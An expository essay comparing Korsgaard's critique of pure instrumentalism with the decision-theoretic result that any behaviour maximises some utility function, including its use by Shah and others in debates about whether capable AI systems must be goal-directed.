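# Can Any Behaviour Count as Rational? Instrumental Reason, Utility Functions and Coherence Arguments about AI

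## What are the two claims, and why compare them?

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends. Philosophers disagree about whether it is the whole of practical reason, which concerns what to do rather than what to believe. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, covers much of the same ground but uses numbers where philosophers speak of ends. In each field someone has argued that the usual standard of rationality, taken alone, rules out no behaviour. Christine Korsgaard made the argument in philosophy. The argument in decision theory became prominent in a dispute over whether advanced AI systems must pursue goals.

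A woman says she wants to get fit. She knows this requires exercise, and she has the time and the health for it, but month after month she does not exercise. Perhaps she is failing to pursue that end. Or perhaps she has another end, such as quiet evenings, and is achieving it fairly well, in which case what she says about fitness is a poor guide to what she is after.

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), an essay on AI risk, describes a robot that constantly twitches and does nothing else. Hardly anyone would say the robot is pursuing something. But then it is hard to name anything it is failing at, and if somebody insisted that twitching was its end, watching the robot would never prove them wrong.

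### Ends and means

An end is what an agent is trying to bring about for its own sake. A means is whatever helps to bring the end about. Some means cause the end, as flicking a switch causes the light to come on. Others are part of the end, as playing one bar is part of playing a sonata, or a precondition of it, as registering for a conference is a precondition of attending. A means can also prevent an obstacle, as when a vaccination helps a student finish the year by protecting her from an illness that might have stopped her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts all of these as means.

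The instrumental principle requires people to take the necessary means to their ends. Someone who intends to go to Alaska, and sees flying as one of several routes, doesn't violate the principle by refusing to fly, because she may be planning to go by sea. She does violate it if she intends to go, believes she will get there only if she intends to fly, and still does not intend to fly. Not every wish is an end. A person can coherently want a BMW for years without being willing to work the sort of job that would pay for one. Kant spoke of "willing" an end, which is closer to intending than to desiring. So we can't judge whether the woman who never exercises violates the principle until we know whether she intends to be fit or would merely like to be.

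There is also more than one way to stop violating the principle. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, says that if you decide to give up smoking, it would be irrational to take no steps towards stopping. But he adds that you ought not to take the means to an end if they would be wicked or crazy. Many philosophers therefore read the principle as requiring you either to take the means or to give up the end. On this reading, the woman on the sofa can satisfy the principle by ceasing to intend to be fit.

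Instrumentalism is the view that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason, so no end is irrational in itself. The view is usually traced to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" and held that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He thought a passion could be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person misjudges causes and effects and so chooses means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies strictly in the judgement and not in the passion.

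Read closely, this is a weaker claim than instrumentalism. The philosopher John Broome imagines a guest in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the only escape is through the open window, but sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames arrive. The guest believes nothing false, so Hume could not call him irrational, but an instrumentalist could, because the guest is not taking the means he knows to be necessary to his end. Because of cases like this, and because Hume thought only judgements could be reasonable or unreasonable, several scholars, including Korsgaard, think he was a sceptic about practical reason altogether, though others dispute that reading. The woman who does not exercise is not mistaken about what exercise does, so she is in the same position as the guest, though with less at stake.

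### Preferences and numbers

Decision theorists begin with preference. To prefer one option to another is, roughly, to judge it more desirable or more worth choosing. On a rival account called revealed preference, which is popular among economists, to prefer an option is just to choose it or be disposed to choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists hold that a preference is a judgement that explains the choice and is not identical with it. If preferences are judgements, the woman on the sofa can prefer fitness and still choose the sofa, which would be impossible if her preferences were simply her choices.

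A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome. Outcomes are the things an agent cares about for their own sake; acts matter to the agent for the outcomes they lead to. Outcomes therefore stand roughly where ends stood above, and acts where means stood. When an agent is unsure which outcome an act will produce, the act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

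EU(act) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a simple example. You are going for a long walk, the chance of rain is 0.6, and you can take an umbrella or leave it. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to you, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives you 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so you should take it.

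If the same three outcomes instead have utilities 4, 2 and 8, free hands are still best and a soaking is still worst. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it at home is now the better choice. Choices under risk therefore depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the gaps using lotteries. Suppose you like Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If you would be indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility ¾. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and unit of a temperature scale. If Amsterdam had utility 1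 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

All this assumes that you value a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if your preferences over lotteries obey certain axioms, they can be described as maximising expected utility. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. The lotteries include ones whose prizes are further lotteries.

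- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a given chance of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A, with C otherwise.

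According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite list of outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on those outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

All of the axioms can be disputed. Many people would refuse any gamble between death and ten dollars, however small the chance of death, which looks like a breach of continuity. Yet the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which also carries a small risk of death. Whether completeness holds depends on what a preference is. If preferences are choices, it holds automatically, since the agent always ends up choosing something, but if they are judgements, an agent may have no view about some pairs of options.

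Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved their theorem "given a finite list of outcomes". It concerns how an agent ranks lotteries over that list, and the proof doesn't determine what belongs on it. Suppose you can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, but not both, before an outing with friends, who may go to the beach or to the courts. If the list contains only "I have a bathing suit" and "I have a racquet", your preference between them will change with your friends' plans. If it contains "I bring a bathing suit to the beach", "I bring a bathing suit to the courts" and so on, your preferences will stay the same. The second list is plainly better here, but the theorem applies to both.

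### The money pump

Why should an agent obey the axioms? One well-known answer is that agents who break them lose things they could have kept. Take someone whose holiday preferences run in a circle: she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the better ticket. She starts with a ticket to Amsterdam and $100. A dealer offers her these trades:

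| Trade | She then holds | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam for Bangkok | Bangkok ticket | $99 |
| Bangkok for Cardiff | Cardiff ticket | $98 |
| Cardiff for Amsterdam | Amsterdam ticket | $97 |

She considered each swap an improvement, but she has now paid $3 to get back the ticket she started with. If the dealer continues and her preferences stay the same, another 32 laps will leave her with $1. Decision theorists call such a person a money pump. Her way of trading is a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. If she had turned down every offer, she would have the same ticket and all her money.

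Arguments like this are called coherence arguments. Their general conclusion is that an agent which cannot be described as maximising expected utility will accept avoidable losses. The pump above supports only transitivity, and the other axioms need their own arguments, some of which are weaker. *On The Independence Axiom*, for instance, defends agents that violate independence, on the grounds that a dealer cannot exploit such an agent if it settles on a plan in advance and sticks to it, whatever it would prefer halfway through.

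### The two claims

The first claim, from Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), is that reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also requires us to have certain ends. Suppose that the instrumental principle, which requires us to take the means to our ends, is the only requirement of practical reason, and that we infer people's ends from what they do. Then nobody can ever break the principle, because each apparent failure to take the means counts as a change of end.

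The second claim needs two more terms. A history is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations up to some point. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history. Suppose a walker goes out on two days. Each day she decides whether to take her umbrella, then sees whether it rains. On the first day she has no history. By the second she has one of four, because she either took the umbrella or left it, and it either rained or stayed dry. Her policy must specify five actions, one for the first day and one for each of the four histories. Each action has two options, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible policies. Some are sensible, but others are bizarre, such as taking the umbrella on the second day only if she left it behind on the first and stayed dry.

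Shah claims that every policy an agent could follow maximises some utility function over histories. One can construct this function by awarding a point for whatever the policy does. If the utility function may reward anything, then describing an agent as maximising expected utility rules out no behaviour. All 32 of the walker's policies maximise some utility function, and so does the robot's policy of twitching after every history.

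Shah was answering the argument that very capable AI systems will not incur avoidable losses that we would notice, so they will look to us like expected utility maximisers, and that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. He replied that the danger comes from goal-directed systems, and the twitching robot is not goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and she disagrees with Shah about how much the coherence arguments can show.

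In both claims, an observer infers an end or a utility function from behaviour, then finds that the behaviour serves it perfectly. Hubin's *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) illustrates the philosophical version of this worry with Saint-Exupéry's king, who is careful to command only what his subjects were going to do anyway. They always obey him, but his commands never guide them. Finlay's *Against All Reason* (2009) accordingly requires that any satisfactory instrumental norm be possible to violate. It is less clear whether decision theory has the same problem, because Korsgaard was asking what it takes for a principle to govern someone, while Shah was asking what we can predict about a machine merely from the fact that some utility function fits it.

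The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of decision theory hints at a link between the two claims. Expected utility theory seems to prescribe both consistent preferences and a preference for the means to one's ends, and the representation theorems seem to show that these are equivalent. But there are many ways to be consistent, and perhaps not all of them amount to taking the means to one's ends.

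If every action fits some end, it is unclear what "rational" and "coherent" exclude. Shah's construction gives a utility function for any policy, including the one followed by the holidaymaker with circular preferences. On that function, paying $3 to get her own ticket back was the best thing she could have done, even though she seems to be exactly the kind of person the two words were meant to exclude.

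## Why might a pure instrumentalist be unable to tell a mistake from a change of end?

A mistake can look exactly like success at something else. In *The Error Condition*, Fix takes an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in which a clown trips as a joke and a clumsy man trips in the same way by accident. An onlooker can't tell which is which from the movements alone, and has to know what each man was trying to do. Korsgaard argued against an account of ends, which she found in Hume, that implies everyone who trips meant to trip.

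Korsgaard called it the empiricist account. According to empiricists, people are reliably motivated to take the means to their ends. Someone who wants a coffee and sees that the café is across the road will normally want to cross the road. She agreed that empiricists can explain this motivation, but objected that a practical reason "must function both as a motive and as a guide" (quoted in Atheist Ethicist's 2018 blog post *Korsgaard 03*), and that empiricists can't explain how it guides.

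### The argument in steps

1. A person's end is whatever he wants most.
2. What he actually does settles what he wants most.
3. So whatever he does serves his end.
4. The instrumental principle requires him to take the means to his end. So whatever he does, he follows it.
5. A principle that nobody could break cannot guide anybody.
6. So, on this account of ends, the instrumental principle cannot guide anybody.

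Korsgaard attributes the first two steps to Hume, and says that what a person does appears to be Hume's "criterion" of what that person wants most. Step 3 depends on the word "settles" in step 2. If conduct were only good evidence of what people want, someone might occasionally do something that didn't match his wants.

Step 2 also needs a qualification about beliefs. Sobel (2007), in *Practical Reasons and Mistakes of Practical Rationality*, recalls Bernard Williams's example of someone who drinks petrol and tonic, thinking it is gin and tonic. His conduct hardly shows that he wanted petrol. So the step should say that what a person does, given what he believes, settles what he wants most. An empiricist can then recognise mistakes that come from false beliefs. But the argument concerns a different failure, in which someone has an end, knows what it requires and still doesn't do it.

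Korsgaard's own case is Howard, whose fear of needles keeps him from a medical treatment. Howard has no false beliefs about the treatment. If reason gives no guidance about which ends to prefer, Korsgaard wrote, then "fear determines what Howard's preferred end is", and he isn't being irrational. Howard may insist that he wants to be well, and he may feel ashamed on the way home. By step 2 neither fact counts, because he refused the treatment, and so avoiding needles was what he wanted most. On this account, the refusal that looked like a failure to pursue his health proves that health was not his end.

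In passages that Fix quotes, Korsgaard also mentions people whom depression has "rendered inert" and people who cannot face an action because the means are painful. We would ordinarily say that something had kept these people, like those who are afraid, from pursuing their ends. But on the empiricist account, the depressed man who stays in bed has taken the means to what he most wanted, which was to stay in bed.

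### Two ways out

Korsgaard thought the problem would disappear if we could distinguish a person's ends from what he actually pursues. She offered the empiricist two ways of doing so, but argued that neither was available to someone who recognises only the instrumental principle.

One way to tell them apart is to say that a person's ends are what he has reason to want. Howard then still has health as an end when he refuses the injection, so his refusal is a mistake. But this requires that reason can determine which ends are worth having, and instrumentalists deny that it can.

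The alternative is to separate what a person thinks he wants, or wants at this moment, from what he "really wants". At this moment Howard wants to get away from the needle, but really he wants to be well. This should appeal more to an instrumentalist, since it makes a person's ends a matter of psychology. Korsgaard thinks it still adds a norm. Anyone who calls Howard irrational for acting on his momentary desire must think he ought to act on the other one. The instrumental principle can't establish that, because it requires him only to take the means to his ends, and the dispute is over which desire sets the end. So the critic needs a further requirement that people do what they really want, even when they are tempted not to.

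Korsgaard suspected that empiricists miss this because they confuse the instrumental principle with prudence, the principle that directs a person to his overall good. In a passage that Atheist Ethicist's *Korsgaard 02* (2018) reproduces, she accused them of taking for granted, because it suited them, that what someone really wants is whatever would be best for him overall. If being well is by definition what Howard really wants, his imprudence will look like a simple failure to take the means to his end, and it is easy to overlook prudence as a separate principle.

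Korsgaard concluded that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, and she called instrumentalism "incoherent".

### Amelia and her mother

Hubin agrees that if conduct determines ends, nobody can fail to serve them, and that a theory of rationality with this result is trivial (he makes the same complaint about defining utility by choice). But he denies that instrumentalists need to think of ends that way.

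Hubin also doubts that Hume thought conduct reveals a person's ends. Hume wrote that people sometimes choose means insufficient for their ends, and Hubin thinks nobody could consistently hold both views. But Hume may be able to, if every such failure begins with a false belief. The man with the petrol chose bad means to a drink of gin, yet his conduct and beliefs together still reveal that he wanted gin. Despite his doubts, Hubin grants Korsgaard her reading of Hume and argues that other instrumentalists can escape the problem.

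Hubin's example is Amelia, who repeatedly and predictably says things that start a quarrel when she talks to her overbearing mother. She speaks voluntarily and intentionally, but she may neither want a quarrel nor be pursuing one. Hubin allows that some people like Amelia unconsciously want to fight, but his argument requires only that some do not. If Amelia wants there to be no quarrel, an instrumentalist can tell her that she has a reason to keep quiet, and she can fail to act on it. Korsgaard had asked for a distinction between a person's ends and what she pursues, but a distinction between her ends and what she *does* is enough to make it possible to violate the instrumental principle.

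A good theory should probably be able to criticise what people pursue as well, so Hubin changes the story. Amelia now holds her tongue to achieve harmony, because she thinks it will make her mother less overbearing and eventually lead to a healthier relationship, which is what she most wants. But only standing up to her mother would achieve that. Hubin suggests that a person's ends are the states of affairs she values in themselves, while her pursuits include everything she sets out to bring about. By that standard, harmony is one of Amelia's pursuits but does nothing for her end, so she would do better to drop it.

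In a third version, Amelia still values the healthy relationship for its own sake, but achieving it would take so much effort that she could achieve none of her other ends. She knows it is hopeless, but she keeps spending time on it as long as she values it. Hubin says she has an instrumental reason to stop valuing it, if she can do so without losing too much. So even an ultimate end is open to a kind of criticism. Howard might have the same kind of reason to get rid of his fear of needles.

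The instrumentalist still can't say that an ultimate end is irrational in itself, whatever its effects on the agent's other ends. Some philosophers think an adequate theory of rationality must be able to say this. Hubin replies that they are begging the question. Everyone can agree that a theory of rationality must be able to tell people to do something they would not otherwise do. But instrumentalists believe that ultimate ends are beyond this sort of criticism, so requiring them to deny it assumes that they are wrong.

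The three versions of Amelia are not equally good answers to Korsgaard. When Amelia pursues harmony, she is mistaken about its effects, and Hubin himself says that her failure to change course in such a case is not a defect in her practical rationality. She is like the man with the petrol. The quarrelsome Amelia is harder to place, because she too lacks information if she doesn't see the quarrel coming. The best example is the Amelia who knows that her project is hopeless but keeps giving up her other ends for it, since no missing fact explains what she does.

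But someone who accepted step 2 would redescribe her too, saying that she most wants to keep trying. Hubin can answer that she values the relationship and not the trying. This claim about her psychology may be true even though her behaviour fits both descriptions. His reply therefore works only if people's conduct does not settle every fact about what they value. That seems plausible for human beings. Hubin points out that a person may be disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, or to get tongue-tied when talking to a celebrity, without valuing either.

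### Where reasons start

Hubin has a separate answer to Korsgaard's argument about what people "really want". Korsgaard said that an instrumentalist who appeals to real desires must add that people ought to pursue them. Hubin finds this puzzling, because instrumentalists have always said that people ought to pursue them, so saying it doesn't take them beyond their own theory.

He thinks, however, that there is a better objection behind hers. Instrumentalism, as he understands it, combines two claims. The first, which hardly anybody disputes, is that if you have a reason to bring something about, you have a reason to do what brings it about. The second is that a person's reasons ultimately come from her own desires or values, which might have been different. The second claim isn't about means, so Korsgaard is right that the instrumentalist believes more than a rule about means. But the same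 would be true of an instrumentalist who drew no distinction between ends and conduct. The objection doesn't depend on whether people can break the rule.

Suppose that reason recommends an action only because it serves one of the agent's ends, that an end can pass on reasons only if there is a reason for the end itself, and that there are no reasons for ultimate ends. Then reason never recommends anything. Hubin calls this the grounding problem. The philosopher Warren Quinn raised a related worry by imagining a man in a peculiar state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. Quinn couldn't see how this state gave the man any reason to turn on radios. Hubin agrees, but says that merely being disposed to do something is not the same as valuing it. Quinn might reply that adding feelings of pleasure or regret to the disposition would not obviously give the man a reason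 either.

Hubin's solution is to deny that ultimate ends need reasons behind them, an idea he borrows from the philosophy of law. A statute is legally valid if lawmakers enacted it in accordance with some more basic law. Hans Kelsen said that we must presuppose the validity of the most basic law. H. L. A. Hart thought it misplaced to ask whether that law is valid, because it is the legal system's test of validity, just as the standard metre bar in Paris was the test of whether other things measured a metre. For Hart, the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, and people just accept it and use it. Hubin says the same of ultimate ends. For an action to be rationally advisable is simply for it to stand in the right relation to what the agent values, and it is a brute fact about her that she values it.

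Hubin accepts that, on his view, to say that someone has a reason to do something means only that it would best promote her ends, and is not an endorsement of doing it. He says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against their reasons in this sense. Korsgaard wanted to know what gives the instrumental principle authority over us. Hubin claims much less for the principle and uses it only to assess actions from the agent's own point of view.

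Other philosophers have tried to keep some of that authority without requiring good ends. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, argues that people can commit themselves to ends they do not endorse. Some procrastinators, for example, are extraordinarily good at avoiding a task they think worthwhile, though they don't believe that avoiding it is worth it. In Korsgaard's view, to choose an end is to accept a general principle about what gives one reason to act. Wallace replies that this leaves no room for someone who goes to the beach while believing that its pleasures give him no reason to skip the class he is supposed to teach. He thinks a decision can set an end without such endorsement, which also suggests how Howard could make a mistake. If Howard decided to have the treatment and then balked at the needle, the decision fixes his end and the refusal departs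 from it. But Wallace concedes to Korsgaard that beliefs and desires alone can't explain instrumental rationality, and that we must add a capacity to choose.

Sobel calls Korsgaard's general claim "fairly obviously mistaken". Williams, for example, said that good deliberation involves using one's imagination, which a person can do badly. Sobel takes more seriously the narrower worry that instrumentalists have said a lot about deliberating with true information but much less about what it is to handle that information badly. A person's conclusion that he should spend his life counting blades of grass does not, by itself, let them say that he reasoned badly. Even Williams's example may be a case of missing information, if the person who fails to imagine an outcome has just not appreciated the facts. Sobel thinks weakness of will is the most obvious case of a mistake without ignorance, and he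 tentatively concludes that the worry does not defeat this family of theories.

Korsgaard's argument therefore puts a condition on instrumentalism rather than refuting it. An instrumentalist who says that people make practical mistakes needs a way to identify people's ends apart from what they do. Hubin uses what people value in itself, and Wallace uses what they have decided. Neither requires the ends to be good.

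### Does a norm have to be breakable?

Step 5 of the argument is a version of the error condition, the claim that a principle is a norm for an agent only if the agent can get it wrong. Comparing the law of gravity with traffic laws shows the claim's appeal. If a piece of fruit fell faster than a supposed law of gravity allowed, physicists would have to correct the law, but when somebody drives on the left on Route 66, the fault is the driver's. If nobody could violate the instrumental principle, it would look more like the law of gravity.

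Hubin thinks the condition is hard to state correctly. It can't require that people actually break the norm, since a law that everyone obeys is still a law. It also can't require that the agent be able to break the norm on that particular occasion. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. Suppose a volunteer refuses because he believes it is wrong to harm innocent people. He couldn't have harmed the other person whatever he did, but the norm still guided him.

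Hubin argues that it need not even be logically possible to break the norm. Someone at a lecture hears a valid proof and wrongly thinks he has spotted a fallacy in it. He believes it is rude to expose a guest speaker's fallacies in public, so he says nothing. He could not have broken this norm, because there was no fallacy to expose, but the norm still explains why he kept quiet.

In both examples, though, the person could break the norm on some other occasion. The volunteer could harm someone outside the laboratory, and the listener could embarrass a speaker whose proof really was fallacious. On the empiricist account, nobody could ever fail to take what he believed to be the means to his end. So Hubin's examples show that step 5 needs more careful wording, but they don't answer the argument against the empiricist, and Hubin doesn't claim that they do.

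He prefers to explain the problem by asking whether conduct is made to fit the norm or the norm is made to fit conduct, and he illustrates this with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. When the prince yawns, the king forbids it. The prince says he can't help it, so the king orders him to yawn. The prince is then too frightened to yawn, so the king orders him sometimes to yawn and sometimes not. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight that evening. The trouble is that the king fits his commands to what he expects to happen. Constant obedience would not be a problem by itself, because a king with perfectly loyal subjects might never be disobeyed and would still be governing them.

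Step 2 fits ends to conduct in the same way. When Howard refuses the needle, the empiricist concludes that avoiding needles was his end. Hubin's diagnosis suggests a better version of step 5, that a principle cannot guide people if what it requires of them is adjusted to whatever they do. Korsgaard's argument then still works against the empiricist, without depending on the claim that every norm must be breakable. The revised argument also allows for a person who always takes the means to her ends, as long as something other than her conduct determines what those ends are.

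Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, attacks the error condition more directly. As Fix explains, Lavin distinguishes several readings of it. The weakest requires that some kind of action would violate the principle. A stronger reading also requires that the agent herself be able to act that way, and the strongest adds that her error must be practical, not just the result of a false belief. Lavin takes Korsgaard to hold the strongest version, and she did write that even a perfectly rational will must be capable of resisting reason if reason is to guide it.

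Lavin has two objections to the strong versions. First, Korsgaard and others think that certain principles bind us because being an agent partly consists in having the capacity to follow them. If being an agent also consisted in having the capacity to violate them, it would commit us no more to following them than to breaking them. Second, someone could in principle become perfectly rational, so that she always acted correctly and not by accident. The strong versions imply that the principles of reason would then no longer be norms for her, which seems absurd. Lavin therefore accepts only the weakest reading.

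Even if he is right, Korsgaard's argument against the empiricist still works. She needs the error to be a practical one, since otherwise the empiricist could point to the man with the petrol. But it is enough that some possible agent could know the means to his end and fail to take them. Steps 1 to 3 rule this out for every agent, however weak-willed.

Fix defends a strong error condition against Lavin. He thinks all of Lavin's readings assume that breaking a principle is something agents *do* in the same sense as following it, and he rejects that assumption. If it were true, I might have two capacities, one for complying and one for deviating. I would then need to know which to use, but I could comply with or deviate from any answer, so the answer would amount to "do this or don't", which nobody can break. Alternatively, my capacity to act might be partly a capacity to comply and partly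 a capacity to deviate. The instruction would then be "do this and don't do it", which nobody can follow.

Fix instead treats deviating as something that can go wrong when a capacity is exercised. Only something that can walk can trip, but tripping is not a second skill. Ryle made the same point about arithmetic, calling the ability to calculate a competence and the ability to miscalculate a liability. Some of these errors do not come from false beliefs. J. L. Austin described a soldier who hears the order to turn right, knows his right from his left, is paying attention, and turns left. Fix concludes that a principle is a norm for my action only if this basic kind of practical error can occur in my action.

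Fix says that even a perfectly rational agent can fail because of events outside her control. A master builder of sandcastles may build further up the beach than the sea has ever reached, and still lose the castle to a wave from an undiscovered underwater volcano. This argument is less convincing. The builder has fallen short of the instrumental principle if it requires people to take means that are in fact sufficient. But many philosophers think it requires people to take the means they believe necessary, in which case she has complied with it and was merely unlucky. Fix's account of tripping is more useful. Whether a stumble is an error depends on what the person was trying to do, so we cannot first look at the stumble and then decide that stumbling was the aim.

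### No practical norms at all

Korsgaard concludes that if the instrumental principle binds us, there are also ends that we are required to have. She assumes that the principle does bind us. Someone who thought that no ends are required could accept this conditional and conclude that the principle doesn't bind us.

Finlay argues in *Against All Reason* that none of the usual interpretations of the instrumental norm meets both of his criteria, one of which is that people can violate it. Millgram (2022), in *Practical Nihilism*, goes further and makes a case for nihilism about practical reasoning, the thesis that there is no such thing as rationally working out what to do. He describes Korsgaard's reasoning in an earlier paper, *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, as a "two-front argument". Instrumentalists hold a position between nihilists, who recognise no practical reasons, and Kantians,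 who think that some reasons hold whatever we happen to want. Any argument for moving from nihilism to instrumentalism can be adapted to support moving on to Kantianism, and a nihilist can use any of the instrumentalist's arguments against the Kantian to attack instrumentalism itself. So we can't remain instrumentalists, but this doesn't tell us whether to become Kantians or nihilists. Korsgaard chooses Kantianism because she thinks nihilism is not a real option. Millgram replies that if it is one, her argument is incomplete, and this objection applies to her 1997 argument too.

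Hubin would say that we can still accept instrumental reasons without becoming nihilists, since he denies that ultimate ends need reasons. His position leaves the nihilist little to attack, because he claims so little authority for instrumental reasons.

Part of Millgram's case for nihilism is that people are very bad at choosing effective means. For centuries doctors used treatments that did not work. Millgram suggests that they cared a great deal about the end, but not enough about whether their methods achieved it to check. He finds the same habit in modern medicine. After two careful trials found that injecting cement into fractured bones worked no better than a placebo, surgeons at a conference still testified that it had helped their patients. This evidence is awkward for a nihilist, however, because if the doctors were bad at curing people, they were trying to do something and failing,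 which is what the empiricist account could not explain.

A cynic could avoid that conclusion by attributing different ends to people. *Practical Nihilism* gives the example of university bureaucrats who organise pointless orientation sessions. The cynic suggests that their real goal may be to look busy, which the sessions achieve very well. Millgram, who has sat in the meetings that produce such events, says this explanation is only rarely correct. Someone who accepted step 2 could not learn that from attending the meetings, because they would already have inferred what the bureaucrats wanted from the fact that the sessions took place.

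## How can any behaviour be made to maximise a utility function?

Decision theorists can make any behaviour maximise a utility function by listing what the agent would do in every situation, then defining a function that gives the agent a point whenever it does what is on the list. They don't have to think of an aim that the behaviour might serve, as a cynic does when he says that university bureaucrats run orientation sessions because they really want to look busy.

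Dewey arrived at this method in *Learning what to value* (2011), while comparing designs for extremely intelligent AI agents. He thought that agents built to collect as much reward as possible would behave badly in a recognisable way. He also considered agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected utility, where utility can depend on everything the agent has done and observed. He wrote in an early draft that it would have been convenient to find a pattern of behaviour that these agents share. He couldn't, because any agent can be described as an agent of this kind. Shah published his essay seven years later, with a slightly different version of the proof, and applied the result to arguments about AI risk.

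### The construction

The proof covers deterministic policies, which give exactly one action after each history.

1. Choose any deterministic policy, and decide how many steps the agent will run for.
2. After each history, give 1 point to the action in the policy and 0 to every other action.
3. Let the utility of a whole run be its total number of points.
4. An agent that follows the policy gets a point at every step. No step is worth more than one point, so no agent can get a higher total.
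5. An agent that departs from the policy at some step misses that point and can't make it up later.

In symbols, if π(h) is the policy's action after history h, then

u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

and the utility of a run is the sum of u(h, a) over its steps.

One of the walker's stranger policies is to leave her umbrella at home on the first day, and to take it on the second day only if she left it behind on the first and stayed dry. Suppose the chance of rain on the first day is 0.6. The table shows how many points she and three other walkers would get under the function built from her policy.

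| What the walker does | Day 1 | Day 2, if day 1 was wet | Day 2, if day 1 was dry | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the strange policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leaves the umbrella both days | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Leaves it, then takes it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Takes it both days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strange policy would still come first if the chance of rain were 0.1 or 0.9. Usually the best choice depends on such probabilities, as it did in the earlier umbrella example. Here she gets her points for what she does with the umbrella and loses none for getting wet, so her beliefs about the weather don't affect which policy is best.

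### Two ways of counting

Dewey's function gives a single point for the whole run, and only if every action in it matches the policy. Shah's gives a point for each step at which the action matches. Usually this makes no difference, but Shah's version can fail if the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts. Suppose a robot can run for up to ten steps, and its policy is to switch itself off at the first. Under Shah's function, it gets one point if it switches off, but nine if it stays on at the first step and then follows the policy for the other nine. Under Dewey's function, it gets one point if it switches off and none if it stays on, as the proof requires. Shah's version works as long as the length of the run is fixed or the run never ends.

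Shah's function handles situations that an agent would never get itself into better than Dewey's does. The walker always leaves her umbrella behind on the first day, so her policy's instructions for the second day after taking it never affect her behaviour. Two of the four second-day histories begin with taking it, so four of the 32 policies, including hers, produce the same behaviour and get full marks from the start. If a friend forced the umbrella on her on the first day, Shah's function would still give her a point for following her policy on the second. On Dewey's function she would already have lost her only point, and nothing she did afterwards would change her score. "The policy is the unique maximiser" can therefore mean that no different behaviour does as well from the first day or, on Shah's function, from any starting point.

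Shah said that others had given the construction before him. A month before his essay, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used a very similar one in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wanted to train AI systems by first learning a reward function from people's feedback, so they needed to show that a suitable reward function exists. Suppose that some possible histories contain only the behaviour we want. We can then reward the agent every few steps if its history so far is one of these, and give it nothing otherwise. An agent that maximised this reward would behave as we want. The same construction also works for every kind of bad behaviour. Leike and colleagues pointed out that learning such a function from a reasonable amount of data might still be impossible in practice.

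### Ten choices

Suppose an agent answers yes or no ten times and observes nothing in between. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers. For each sequence, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other 1,023, so only that sequence maximises the function.

The claim that the agent will say yes every time excludes 1,023 of the 1,024 possible sequences. The claim that it will say yes more often than no is much vaguer, but it still excludes 638. The claim that it will maximise some utility function doesn't exclude any of them.

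Watching the agent's earlier answers doesn't help us predict the next one. Suppose it has said yes nine times. Two of the 1,024 functions still fit, one on which the tenth answer will be yes and one on which it will be no, and nothing in the construction favours either. We can't tell which function is right until the agent has given its tenth and last answer.

An even easier way to show that every behaviour maximises some utility function is to give all 1,024 sequences the same utility, say 0. Every sequence is then optimal, because none is better than any other. An obvious objection is that an agent to whom everything is equally good isn't maximising anything in an interesting sense. We might therefore require the agent's behaviour to be better than every alternative. That rules out the constant function but still allows every behaviour, since each of the 1,024 sequences is strictly best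 under the function made for it.

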